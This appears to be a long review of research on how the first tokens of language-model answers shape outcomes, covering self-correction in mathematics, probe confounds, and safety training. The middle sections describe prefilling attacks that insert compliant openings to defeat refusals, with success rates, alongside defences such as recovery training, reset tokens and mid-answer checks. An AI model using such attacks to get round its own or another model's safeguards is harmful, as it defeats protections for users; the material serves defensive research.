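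Across seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the full method raised accuracy by an average of 1.1 points on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.7 on GSM8K. Adding GPT-4o's explanations of each error raised the gains to 1.4 and 0.9. Much of the gain came from the first stage, which doesn't teach correction. Averaging the paper's results for that stage alone gives gains of 0.9 and 0.3 points, so learning to correct errors added only 0.2 to 0.6 points.

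Flagging more errors did not make a model more accurate. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the new method flagged about a third of the wrong steps and reached 51.0% on MATH, or 51.7% with explanations. Two earlier methods flagged at least half of the wrong steps but scored below 49%, worse than the 50.4% the model scored without any of this training. A model that corrects itself too readily can try to fix steps that were right.

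*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) trains a model to continue from the beginnings of failed attempts. Every model in its tests became less accurate as the misleading beginning got longer, but models trained this way declined more slowly. They also benefited slightly less from correct beginnings, perhaps because they had learned to rely less on earlier reasoning.

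### Hard questions cause both bad starts and bad endings

A hard question makes both a bad start and a bad ending more likely, so mixing questions can inflate the correlation between the two, as it can for reward model scores. Suppose a model gets the first step right 90% of the time on an easy question and 10% of the time on a hard one, gets the final answer right at the same rates, and the two are independent within each question. If half of the attempts are at each question, the correlation between good starts and good endings is 0.64, slightly more than the 0.60 that Liao and colleagues found.

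Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows how large this effect can be. He examined *probes*, small programs that use a model's internal activity to predict whether its answer will be right. Researchers often rate probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random successful attempt above a random failed one. Guessing gets 0.5. Bulut closely reconstructed a published probe that predicts from the first four tokens. Its AUROC was 0.849 when he mixed attempts at different problems, but 0.496 among attempts at the same problem.

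The overall score is a weighted average:

AUROC(all pairs) = λ × AUROC(same problem) + (1 − λ) × AUROC(different problems)

Here λ is the share of success-failure pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. If a study has only one attempt per problem, λ is zero and the result doesn't compare attempts at the same problem. A measure of each problem's difficulty that ignored the solution's text scored 0.873 on 192,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 models.

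In a further test on two small models, Bulut added internal signals from the first 512 tokens to a prediction based on the question alone. The score rose from 0.83 to 0.85, which could easily be chance, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. These tests used only very early signals, so a longer passage of reasoning could still be much more informative.

Question difficulty can't explain all of the accuracy gap that Liao and colleagues found between correct and incorrect first steps. In their hardest group, the model solved each question at most a third of the time. If the first step made no difference within a question, accuracy after a correct first step could not exceed 33%, so the gap could not exceed 33 points. They measured a gap of 43 points. The first step must therefore predict whether the final answer is correct within at least some questions, partly because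 a correct first step, by their definition, already leads to the right answer.

The altered-number test, LaBoR and the experiments by Silver and by von Recum control for question difficulty by running the same questions with and without the change. *VERS* goes further by continuing the same text in different ways. Kang and colleagues compare the first and last answers of the same solution, so differences in difficulty can't explain their gain of 1.4 to 3.5 points. However, their shares of confirmatory and corrective reflections depend heavily on how hard the questions are.

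### Dropping weak starts

Mixed data can exaggerate how much first steps help in choosing among attempts at one question. Liao and colleagues tested whether first steps do help. For each question, a model wrote 64 openings of 512 tokens, and a process reward model scored them. The first model finished only the 16 highest-scoring openings, and their most common answer became the final answer. Compared with finishing all 64, this used 71% to 72% fewer tokens, and average accuracy on four sets of mathematics and science questions changed by between −0.1 and +1.1 points across the four models tested.

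The program saves about the same number of tokens whichever 16 solutions it keeps. For the smallest model on AIME 2024, 64 full solutions took about 781,000 tokens per question, or roughly 12,200 each. Finishing only 16 and stopping the other 48 at 512 tokens takes about 220,000. The steady accuracy is weaker evidence for the judge than it seems, because the most common of 16 answers is often the same as the most common of 64. A better test would compare the chosen 16 with 16 picked at random.

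Replacing the judge with one ten times larger, or with a reward model for whole answers, made little difference. This could mean that all three choose well or that it hardly matters which opening is chosen. But accuracy fell when the judge was given only 256 tokens. A random choice would do equally well at any length, so this suggests that the choice of opening matters and that the judge chooses poorly from very short openings.

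### Cutting an attempt and writing the ending again

Another way to compare attempts at a question is to test whether each reaches the same answer again after part of its reasoning is rewritten. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) let a model finish a solution, delete the last quarter of its reasoning, and have the model write a new ending. If the new ending reaches the same answer, the attempt is *prefix-consistent*. The method needs neither a reward model nor access to the model's internal probabilities.

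Right answers returned more often than wrong ones for all five models on all four tests. The largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, gave these results:

| Test | Right answer returns | Wrong answer returns |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience-Olympiad | 66.0% | 22.3% |
| HMMT, February 2026 | 87.8% | 48.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 95.5% | 61.7% |
| Brumo 2025 | 83.8% | 56.7% |

The researchers calculated these rates separately for each problem that had both right and wrong attempts, then averaged them, so the gap can't come from some problems being harder than others. On the HMMT problems, the check would favour a right attempt over a wrong one at the same problem about 70% of the time, counting ties as half.

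The table also shows that on HMMT, 52% of wrong attempts reached a different answer with a new ending, so at most 52% of these failed attempts could have recovered. The true share is probably lower, because the new answer may also be wrong. A changed answer also doesn't always mean that the model overcame a bad start, since the first three quarters may have been sound and only the original ending wrong.

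Right answers can recur more often than wrong ones even if the prefix has no influence. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time, whatever it has written before. A right answer then recurs in 40% of cases and a wrong one in 10%. The method may therefore partly be detecting that the right answer is more common than any single wrong one, which a majority vote already uses.

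The method still improves on majority voting, however. Iwase and colleagues count both the original and the new answer as votes, and give more weight to an answer that returns. With only two possible answers, an attempt that switches between them gives each the same weight, so it cancels out. What remains is the share of attempts that reach the right answer and return to it, π × r_C, against the share that do the same with the wrong one, (1 − π) × r_W. Here π is the model's usual success rate, and r_C and r_W are the return rates for right and wrong answers. With enough attempts, the right answer wins if

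π > r_W / (r_C + r_W)

With the HMMT rates, the threshold is 0.481 / (0.878 + 0.481), or about 0.35, whereas a simple majority vote would need a success rate above 0.5. Across the 20 combinations of model and test, the weighted vote nearly matched ordinary voting's best accuracy with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens, including those in the rewritten endings. It helped least where single attempts were already almost as accurate as the vote.

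### How far the results apply to stronger models

Most of these models are small or date from 2025 or earlier. The largest include two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B-A22B and GPT-OSS-120B. In most of the comparisons, larger models recovered better from inserted errors, so the 10% that small models managed in Silver and colleagues' test is a poor guide to current systems. However, confirmatory reflections outnumbered corrective ones in every model that Kang and colleagues studied, whatever its size.

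Nobody appears to have published comparable measurements for the strongest commercial models of 2026. One obstacle is that outsiders generally can't insert text into those models' private reasoning. With three older commercial models, OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Liao and colleagues instead pasted the flawed start into the user's message and told the model to treat it as its own. The results did not follow the pattern of the open models, and they advise against relying on this format because a model may treat the pasted text as part of the question.

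## Refusals that come after a harmful-sounding opening

Just as a model can recover from a wrong step in mathematics and reach the right answer, it can recover from a willing-sounding opening to a harmful request by refusing later, as in the email answer that begins "Sure, here is how to get into the account". Ordinary safety training does little to teach late refusal, because nearly all the refusals in the training data start at the first word. Researchers have trained models to refuse late, to delete what they have written, or to reconsider partway through.

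### Why the first words often settle it

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful requests to two small chat models. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a version of Gemma 7B began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

The researchers then compared each chat model with its *base model*, the same network before its training as an assistant. They ran both models through the same harmful answers, token by token, and measured how much their predictions for the next token differed:

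D = Σ P(v) log(P(v) / Q(v))

P(v) is the chat model's probability for token v, Q(v) is the base model's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. This quantity, the *KL divergence*, is zero when the two models' predictions are identical. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so safety training had mainly changed how an answer begins. Once a harmful answer had begun, the chat model continued it much as the base model would have. Qi and colleagues call this *shallow safety alignment*.

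They trace it to the training data. Example answers written by people don't start helping with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers. Once it has learned to refuse at once, it rarely writes a harmful opening, so training rarely penalizes what it writes after one.

The probability of a harmful answer is roughly a product:

P(harmful answer) = P(willing opening) × P(harm | willing opening)

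Suppose a model opens willingly in one of every 1,000 answers to harmful requests, and 90% of those answers go on to give harmful content. Fewer than one answer in 1,000 is harmful, so the model looks almost perfectly safe in ordinary tests. But if a safe answer scores 1 and a harmful one 0, the expected score after a willing opening is only 0.1. Ordinary training makes willing openings rarer but may barely change how often harmful content follows them.

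*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds that models tend to stay consistent with their earlier text, which makes it hard for them to refuse once they have started to comply.

### Inserted openings change the ending

A refusing opening might predict a refusal only because harmful requests lead to both. Researchers can test whether the opening itself makes a refusal more likely by inserting one.

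When Qi and colleagues prefilled Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful answers rose from near zero to 42.1%, and with 40 tokens it reached 57.0%. The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When they prefilled its answers with the opening words of a refusal, this fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording. The base model had presumably learned from ordinary text that people who begin by declining seldom go on to help.

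Newer models had the same weakness. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found that inserting 25 tokens at the start of a model's answer could reduce refusals from nearly 100% to below 10%, including in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but after 100 tokens it refused less than 25% of the time. The newest Claude models reject prefilling, but anyone who runs an open model can still write the start of its answers.

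Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, inserted refusing openings into the answers of *agents*, models that carry out tasks by using tools. They had first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmless examples of web browsing and coding. This made it better at such tasks but also more willing to carry out harmful ones. They then began each of its responses with "I can't":

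| Opening | Harmful web tasks refused | Harmless web tasks completed | Harmful coding tasks refused | Harmless coding tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 0% | 22.4% | 2.6% | 84.3% |
| "I can't" | 100% | 10.3% | 11.1% | 46.8% |

The researchers inserted the same words whatever the task, so the harmfulness of the request can't explain the difference between the rows. An opening can therefore affect how a response ends, as well as predict it. The size of the effect varies. Among coding tasks, the inserted words nearly halved the agent's success rate on harmless ones, but only reduced the share of harmful ones it carried out from 63.4% to 48.1%.

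Better-chosen openings interfere much less with harmless tasks. Hahm and colleagues had a language model propose 100 openings and picked the one that best combined refusing harmful tasks with completing harmless ones. On average, openings chosen this way raised refusals by 68.3 percentage points on harmful web tasks and 44.6 on harmful coding tasks. Success on harmless tasks fell by only 1.8 points in both areas.

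The position of the text also mattered. The Llama web agent refused 79.4% of harmful tasks when its answer began with a selected opening, but only 14.3% when text optimized in the same way was placed at the end of the user's prompt. But adding text to the prompt can also work. The researchers couldn't insert openings into the answers of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, so they added text to the prompt instead, and refusals of harmful coding tasks rose by 66 points.

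Changing the model's *activations*, the numbers its network computes at each token, can have the same effect as inserting words. Hahm and colleagues trained a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. When they shifted the web agent's activations in the direction the probe associated with harm, refusals of harmful tasks rose from 0% to 95.9%. The agent also refused more harmless tasks, as it did when "I can't" was inserted.

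*ShallowDefend* (2026) deliberately uses early commitment. The model writes an explicit decision before its reply, and training strengthens both the decision and the reply that follows from it. Experiments that overwrote the decision confirmed that it controls the reply.

### Training models to refuse late

The direct remedy is to give the model examples of the recovery that ordinary training leaves out. Qi and colleagues built 256 *safety recovery examples*, each with a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. Training minimizes

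L = −log P(r | x, h≤k)

where h≤k is the first k tokens of the harmful answer. Half the time k is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The loss covers only the refusal, so the model doesn't practise writing the harmful part. The examples read oddly, because the text breaks off and a refusal follows without any transition. To preserve the model's usefulness, the researchers mixed in harmless requests with the model's original answers.

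After this training, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers in 2.8% of cases with five inserted tokens and 4.5% with 40, down from 42.1% and 57.0%. It also became safer when nobody inserted anything. In a test that varied how the software samples tokens, which makes unusual openings more likely, the success rate of attacks on the same set of requests fell from 54.9% to 11.3%. The model lost little general usefulness, winning 49.5% of comparisons against a fixed older model, down from 51.8%.

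Recovery is less reliable when the harmful beginning is much longer than those used in training. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues tested a Gemma model with this kind of recovery training on such beginnings. After 500 tokens, it refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests. The original model did far worse, refusing at most 1.3% of the time. Still, the result suggests that the trained model's ability to recover was partly specific to the lengths it had practised.

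*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) deepens the effect by training in stages. Averaged over three models, staged training suppressed unsafe text at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did, and the models resisted prefilling better.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, argue that the training signal itself weakens at later positions, so safety training stops before it has finished changing them. They look for tokens to which the base model still gives a higher probability than the chat model. Most turn out to be punctuation, formatting and common words, with little harmful content. In a first experiment, they lowered the scores of these tokens as the model wrote:

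new score(v) = s_chat(v) − α × (s_base(v) − s_chat(v))

The scores s are the raw numbers that the software converts into probabilities, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With four inserted tokens, harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. The method requires running two models at once, so the researchers then trained the chat model to suppress the same tokens without help. The table shows how often it still gave harmful answers after longer inserted beginnings:

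| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B-Instruct | 96.1% | 16.4% |

Scores on general tests changed by about a point or less. The benefit varied widely across the four models, one of which still gave harmful answers almost half the time. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the only model on which Bach and colleagues compared the two methods, the simpler recovery examples did almost as well, at 0.8%. That result also suggests that weak signals are only part of the explanation, since the model readily learns to refuse at later positions when the examples call for it.

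### A token that discards the draft

A late refusal leaves the bad beginning in the answer. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, gave models a way to remove it. The model can write a special reset token and start a new answer, and the software deletes the token and everything before it from the final output. The model can still read the discarded draft while writing the replacement, which may help it avoid the same problem.

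Training has two stages. In the first, the model sees the beginning of an unsafe answer and learns to write the reset token followed by a safe answer. In the second, it learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. In some pairs, the better answer starts unsafely, then resets and gives a safe answer, while the worse one is unsafe throughout. In the others, the better answer is safe, while the worse one starts safely, then resets needlessly and gives an unsafe answer.

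The models rarely reset until after the second stage of training. On a set of 1,033 safety prompts, Llama-3-8B reset 0.2% of the time after the first stage and 49.9% after the second, while Gemma-2-2B went from 2.4% to 60.6%. Unsafe answers from the Llama model fell to 1.5%, compared with 5.2% for a version trained on the same data without resets. For Gemma, the figures were 6.1% and 10.8%.

When a willing opening was inserted, the Llama model with reset training gave unsafe answers 2.6% of the time, compared with 85.0% without the training. The researchers also measured recovery from openings the models wrote themselves. In the main test, the software always chose the most probable token. When it drew tokens at random, unsafe answers rose from 5.2% to 14.4% for the ordinary Llama model and from 1.5% to 2.8% for the reset model. With ten random answers to each prompt, the ordinary model produced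 at least one unsafe answer for 66% of prompts and the reset model for 16%. Reset training therefore also helps with openings that arise by chance.

The Llama model reset on half the safety prompts, although its ordinary counterpart gave unsafe answers to only about one in twenty. Some resets must therefore have been unnecessary, as Zhang, Chi and colleagues acknowledge. Training may also have made unsafe drafts more common, because the preferred answer in one kind of training pair begins with an unsafe draft. A needless reset does less harm than a false stop, since the user still gets an answer, but it wastes the draft. On the safety prompts, users waited about a second longer for the first useful token, and the system produced about 12% fewer useful tokens per second. Making the reset token slightly less likely recovered most of the lost speed with little loss of safety. On ordinary requests,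 the models almost never reset.

The method is weaker against some other attacks. Disguised requests written in the style of manual attacks still succeeded 37% of the time against the Llama reset model and 60% of the time against the Gemma reset model. The researchers conclude that none of their models is adequately protected against a determined attacker.

### Deleting only the harmful passage

A full reset makes sense when the whole answer is a mistake, but it discards useful work when a model has written several pages of good code and then one offensive comment. In *BSAFE*, Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to mark a passage that breaks a rule, copy it, write a replacement and carry on. Each mark includes the type of violation, so a developer can make corrections of one type more or less likely. A medical researcher, for example, could switch off the rule against medical information.

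Sel, Li and colleagues tested this on 100 answers that began helpfully and then turned harmful. An ordinary Gemma 2 9B failed in 52% of cases, a version with resets in 45% and BSAFE in 9%. This test favours BSAFE because it resembles BSAFE's training data. But on a separate set of harmful answers, BSAFE failed 5.7% of the time and the ordinary model 61.0%.

They also examined the effect of training a safe model further on harmful examples. Qi and colleagues had proposed keeping the probabilities of the first few tokens close to their original values during this training. With this method, a BSAFE model gave harmful answers 5.3% of the time in an ordinary test, but 80.3% of the time when an inserted opening bypassed those tokens. Protecting the tokens that trigger a correction, at any position, reduced these rates to 3.3% and 7.7%. In terms of the product above, the first method protected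 only the probability of a willing opening, while the second also protected the model's ability to recover from one.

BSAFE hardly changed scores on mathematics problems, but its kind of training data made general answers worse, which its own tests did not show. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) compared general answers from a model trained on such data with those of a standard model. Another language model rated the BSAFE-style answers better only 28.2% of the time. The successor method, RLBF, therefore inserts harmful passages into good answers written by the model being trained. With this data, the model won 49.4% of comparisons.

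RLBF also simplifies the correction. The model outputs the type of violation and a command to delete the last X tokens, and the software removes them. Each correction uses about 73 fewer tokens than in BSAFE, which saves roughly three seconds at typical speeds.

After practising on 300,000 prepared examples, the model trains by reinforcement learning on its own answers, with another language model as critic. The rewards are:

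| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a safe answer without deleting anything | +1 |
| Leaves a violation in place | −1 |
| Deletes a passage that was safe | −0.5 |
| Deletes a violation and continues well | +1 |
| Deletes a violation and continues badly | −0.2 |

These numbers determine how likely a violation must be before the model should delete a passage. Let p be the probability that the last passage was a violation, and suppose corrections always succeed. On average, deleting the passage earns p − 0.5(1 − p) and leaving it earns (1 − p) − p. Deleting is better when p is above 3/7, or about 43%.

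A corrected violation also earns the same reward as no violation, so training does little to discourage violations that the model can reliably delete. On harmful requests from real users, RLBF models gave harmful answers 1% to 2% of the time, compared with 14% to 17% for models trained only on the prepared examples. But when the researchers prevented one RLBF model from deleting text, its rate rose from 1% to 18%, close to the 22% of a model trained by reinforcement learning without deletion. Most of the improvement therefore came from correcting harmful text after writing it, which is consistent with how the rewards work.

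Reinforcement learning made little difference when an attacker inserted harmful text partway through a response. Models trained with and without it failed 3% to 7% of the time. Reinforcement learning used 550 of the about 800 GPU hours (hours on one specialized processor) needed per model. General test scores stayed about the same.

### Asking again partway through

The methods described so far change the model, whereas Any-Depth Alignment changes how the software runs it. In a chat, a hidden marker signals the start of the model's answer, and nearly all the refusals in its training came directly after this marker. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues found that inserting the marker again in the middle of a harmful answer often makes the model refuse, as it would at the start of an answer.

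They turned this into a regular check. Every 100 tokens or so, the software makes a temporary copy of the answer, adds the marker and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software stops the answer and shows the refusal. Otherwise it discards the copy and continues the original answer. With this check, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 inserted tokens.

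A second version doesn't wait for the model to write anything. It reads the activations at the inserted marker and uses a linear probe to decide whether the answer so far is harmful. The probe was more than 99.5% accurate on the researchers' validation data. Probes that read the last ordinary token did much worse. These are the refusal rates for Gemma 2 9B after 500 tokens of harmful text, over four sets of requests:

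| Method | Refused |
|---|---|
| No defence | 0% to 1.3% |
| Recovery training | 47.0% to 61.3% |
| Marker, then a short continuation | 79.2% to 93.6% |
| Marker, then a probe | 99.7% to 100% |

The probe stayed close to 100% at depths of up to 2,500 tokens. It also worked on a DeepSeek model that rarely refused when given the marker, which suggests that a model can represent harm internally without refusing.

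The probe caused few false stops. It flagged 0.4% of answers to a set of harmless requests that contain alarming words, and at most 1.8% on each of seven ordinary benchmarks. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds, regardless of the answer's length. But the probe requires access to the model's activations, which outside developers don't get for most commercial models. For those models, they can use only the version with the marker, and only where the service allows it.

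### When the refusal comes too late

All these methods can rescue an answer that only sounds compliant, like the email example, but if the user has already read harmful instructions, a later refusal can't undo that.

Researchers differ on how to count an answer that gives harmful content and then refuses. For models without an added check, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues searched the 50 tokens after the harmful beginning for phrases such as "I cannot". A model could therefore pass by refusing after hundreds of tokens of harmful instructions. The judge in the BSAFE tests failed any answer that gave harmful information, even if the answer then refused to give more. The same answer could pass in one paper and fail in the other, so their percentages are not comparable.

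The first rule makes sense for prefilling because the attacker supplied the harmful beginning, and a refusal withholds everything the model would have added. If the model had written those 500 tokens itself, the user would have received new harmful instructions. A refusal rate of nearly 100% after inserted text therefore shows that the model will stop, but not how much it would reveal before stopping.

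Deleting harmful text can undo the harm if the user hasn't seen it yet. Zhang, Chi and colleagues remove the discarded draft when the answer is complete, so with streaming the user may already have read it. RLBF's designers suggest holding back a small buffer of recent tokens, but the buffer has to be at least as long as the passage the model deletes. Any-Depth Alignment's designers accept that a few harmful tokens may reach the user between checks. Users may also see harmful text before an external monitor halts it.

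### Forecasting a refusal from the reasoning

When a model reasons before it answers, there is an earlier chance to intervene, because the user may not see the reasoning. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) tested whether people and programs could tell from the reasoning if the final answer would be safe.

Five open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters received harmful requests from three benchmarks. Their reasoning often gave mixed signs of whether they would comply. In one case, a model noted that the request was illegal and that it should not respond, then gave the harmful instructions anyway. Other models considered how to comply and then refused.

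The forecasters included seven graduate students in computer science, several OpenAI models including GPT-4.1, smaller text classifiers, and a linear probe that read the model's activations at the end of a sentence of reasoning. On a shared test of 60 cases, the probe, trained on only 100 examples, did best. GPT-4.1 did worse even when it saw the same examples. The students who studied the examples did worse than those who hadn't, apparently because they picked up on irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning.

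The larger tests used an F1 score that combines two percentages: how many of the answers forecast as safe really were safe, and how many of the safe answers the forecaster found. These are the scores for a 7-billion-parameter model called s1.1:

| Forecaster | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing at the usual rate | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.1 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, reading the text | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
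| Classifier that flags harmful text | 51.8 | 52.0 | 58.7 |
| Linear probe on activations | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |

The harm classifier's low score shows how an output's quality so far can differ from its expected outcome. The classifier may correctly detect harmful content in the reasoning, but that content only moderately predicts whether the answer will be harmful.

The probe's lead was smaller on other models. On StrongReject, it scored 56.3 and 58.0 for two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, while the best text-based method scored 44.0 and 52.4. On a second measure, which doesn't depend on where the forecaster draws the line between safe and unsafe, a text classifier did slightly better than the probe for one of these models and clearly better for the other.

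Chan and colleagues tested early forecasts by applying the probe to unfinished reasoning. Its F1 score rose steadily from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end. They judge that a reliable forecast needs about half the reasoning. Probes trained on complete reasoning worked better on partial reasoning than probes trained to forecast from it. The researchers take this as a sign that models often decide early whether to comply.

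The starting score of 50 is well above the 27 expected from guessing, so the request alone provides much of the information. The tests also mix different requests. As with the mathematics probes that Bulut examined, part of the probe's success may therefore come from recognizing which requests the model tends to refuse.

The models in this study had safety-trained predecessors but received no further safety training after learning to reason, and they gave many harmful answers. Commercial models usually get that training, so their reasoning may relate to their answers differently. Chan and colleagues also caution that the activations may correlate with the answer without causing it. Because every request was harmful, the tests don't measure how often the probe would wrongly predict a harmful answer to an ordinary question.

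## Hedged openings and what first words reveal

An answer that opens with "I can't" often ends as a refusal. The opening "I'm not sure about this one" is harder to interpret. It came before the right city in the answer about Australia's capital, but a model could also write it before wrongly naming Sydney.

### Four openings that look alike

A *hedge* is a phrase that expresses doubt, such as "I think" or "might". Some hedges reflect real uncertainty and appear more often before wrong answers, while others are habits that appear just as often before right ones. A *neutral preamble*, such as "It is", delays the answer without expressing doubt. A *needed caveat* belongs in a good answer. For example, if a user asks "Of which tribe was this chief?" without naming the chief, a good answer starts by pointing that out.

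| Opening | Example | Effect on the expected outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge from real uncertainty | "I'm not sure, but I think it's Sydney" | Lowers it |
| Hedge of habit | "I think it's Canberra", from a model that starts every answer this way | None |
| Neutral preamble | "It is" | Almost none |
| Needed caveat | "You haven't said which chief you mean" | Raises it, if answers without the caveat score worse |

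How far a hedge should move the forecast depends on how often the model hedges before each kind of ending:

odds of a good ending after a hedge = odds before × P(hedge | good ending) / P(hedge | bad ending)

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and hedges in 7 of the right answers and 12 of the 30 wrong ones. Its hedged answers are right 37% of the time (7 of 19), and its unhedged answers 78% of the time (63 of 81). If the model instead hedged in 40% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, both hedged and unhedged answers would be right 70% of the time.

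Wording alone can't distinguish the cases in the first two rows of the table. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that people also hedge to be polite and protect their credibility, and models learn from human-written text. According to *Saying More Than They Know* (2026), earlier research on hedging does not distinguish performed hesitancy from genuine expressions of uncertainty.

### How well hedges predict wrong answers

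Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked five open models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version missing a key detail. Two raters marked the hedges that the models wrote without being asked how confident they were.

Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. The models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so by the formula above, seeing a hedge lowers the chance that an answer is right from about 56% to 36%. The absence of a hedge was only weak evidence that an answer was right, because 75.3% of wrong answers had none. The wording distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

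When the question lacked a key detail, the models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time. When they did answer, only 5.7% of their answers mentioned the gap or stated an assumption. Hedges are hard to identify. The two raters who scored the wording agreed only moderately at first, and agreed fully only after rereading the definitions and scoring it again.

Hedging is also only weakly linked to wrong answers in chains of thought. *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2025) measured the share of sentences containing a hedge in reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The correlation between this share and accuracy ranged from −0.24 to −0.04, so hedging explained at most 6% of the variance in accuracy. Some individual words, such as "guess" and "stuck", were clearer signs of a wrong answer. The typical share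 of hedged sentences was about 10% on a set of mathematics problems and 20% on a much harder general test. Hedges therefore partly reflect how hard the question is, which a judge could also estimate from the question itself.

*SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) found a stronger pattern in seven models answering multiple-choice questions. When the reasoning contained no hedges, the answer was right 96.1% of the time, compared with about 80% overall. When it contained at least one, the answer was still right about 75% of the time, calculated from the paper's totals. The hedged and unhedged answers are to different questions, and easy questions probably produce less hedging, so difficulty may explain part of the gap.

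Models also differ greatly in how often they hedge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote no hedges in 53% of cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote none in fewer than 1%. Both figures come from summaries of the reasoning, which may omit some hedges.

Pandey and colleagues also take account of what follows the doubt. Their main measure is

hedge-to-verify ratio = number of hedges / (number of checking phrases + 1)

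Checking phrases include "let me check" and "substitute back". Reasoning with one hedge and no checks scores 1, but the score falls to 0.25 if three checks follow. A judge who reads only the opening may therefore see the doubt but not the checks that resolve it.

Other words that sound like doubt are no easier to interpret. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports that sentences starting with "wait" or "but" are common both before and after a model has settled on its answer. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that the words associated with correct reasoning depend on how a model was trained, though they change little with its size. A list of warning words that works for one model may therefore fail for one trained differently.

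### Signals behind the first words

A model's activations might be a better early sign of success than its words. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) trained probes on the activations of two 8-billion-parameter models as they solved mathematics problems. After only four tokens of reasoning, a probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.84 whether the answer would be right. Predictions based on text length and the model's uncertainty about the next token reached at most 0.59.

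Half of David's problems were easy and half were hard, and Qwen3-8B solved the easy ones 85.1% of the time and the hard ones 32.1% of the time. Knowing only which group a problem came from would give an AUROC of about 0.77, so much of the probe's success may come from recognizing hard problems. When Bulut tested a similar four-token probe on attempts at the same problem, it did no better than guessing.

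*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* uses the way a model's uncertainty rises and falls over its full reasoning to predict whether its answer is correct. The predictions reach an AUROC of up to 0.807, but they don't help a judge who has only the opening.

The evidence on hedged openings is thin, because none of these studies both isolates hedges in the first sentence and compares several answers to the same question. If a model's hedged answers have turned out worse in the past, a judge can reasonably lower its forecast for the final answer a little after a hedge. It should make a smaller reduction when choosing among attempts at one question, because every attempt faces the same difficulty. It shouldn't lower its rating of the quality so far, since "I'm not sure" is not an error.

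### Training on the first half of each answer

If first words say so little about correctness, it is surprising how much they reveal about which answer people prefer. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, cut both answers in each preference pair to the same fraction of their length and trained reward models on what was left. They then tested the models on RewardBench, a standard set of complete answers. These are the accuracies for three datasets of mostly AI-written answers and for SHP, which people wrote:

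| Training data | Full answers | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |
| SHP | 70.1% | 70.6% | 69.9% | 68.8% | 67.1% |

Overall, training on the first half worked about as well as training on everything, and with RLHFlow it worked better. But accuracy on different tasks changed substantially in opposite directions. With the first 40% of the Skywork answers, accuracy on reasoning rose from 70.4% to 81.0%, while accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 80.7% to 70.4%. The omitted text must have contained something useful about chat.

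In a separate test on UltraFeedback, the researchers cut answers to as little as 10% of their length. Average accuracy across four qualities, including helpfulness and truthfulness, was 70.5%, compared with 88% for full answers.

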